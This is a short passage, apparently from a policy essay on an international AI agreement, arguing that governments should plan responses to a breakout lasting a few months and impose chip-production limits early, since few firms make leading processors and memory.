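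Governments should therefore plan the agreement's response around a breakout that takes a few months, and limit chip production for as long as the agreement is meant to last. If they can agree on only one of these at first, the short-term response is more urgent, because the chips for a fast breakout already exist. Production controls can't wait long, though, because if they started in year three, a plant begun in year one might already be making chips. They are also fairly easy to start, since so few companies make leading processors and memory.
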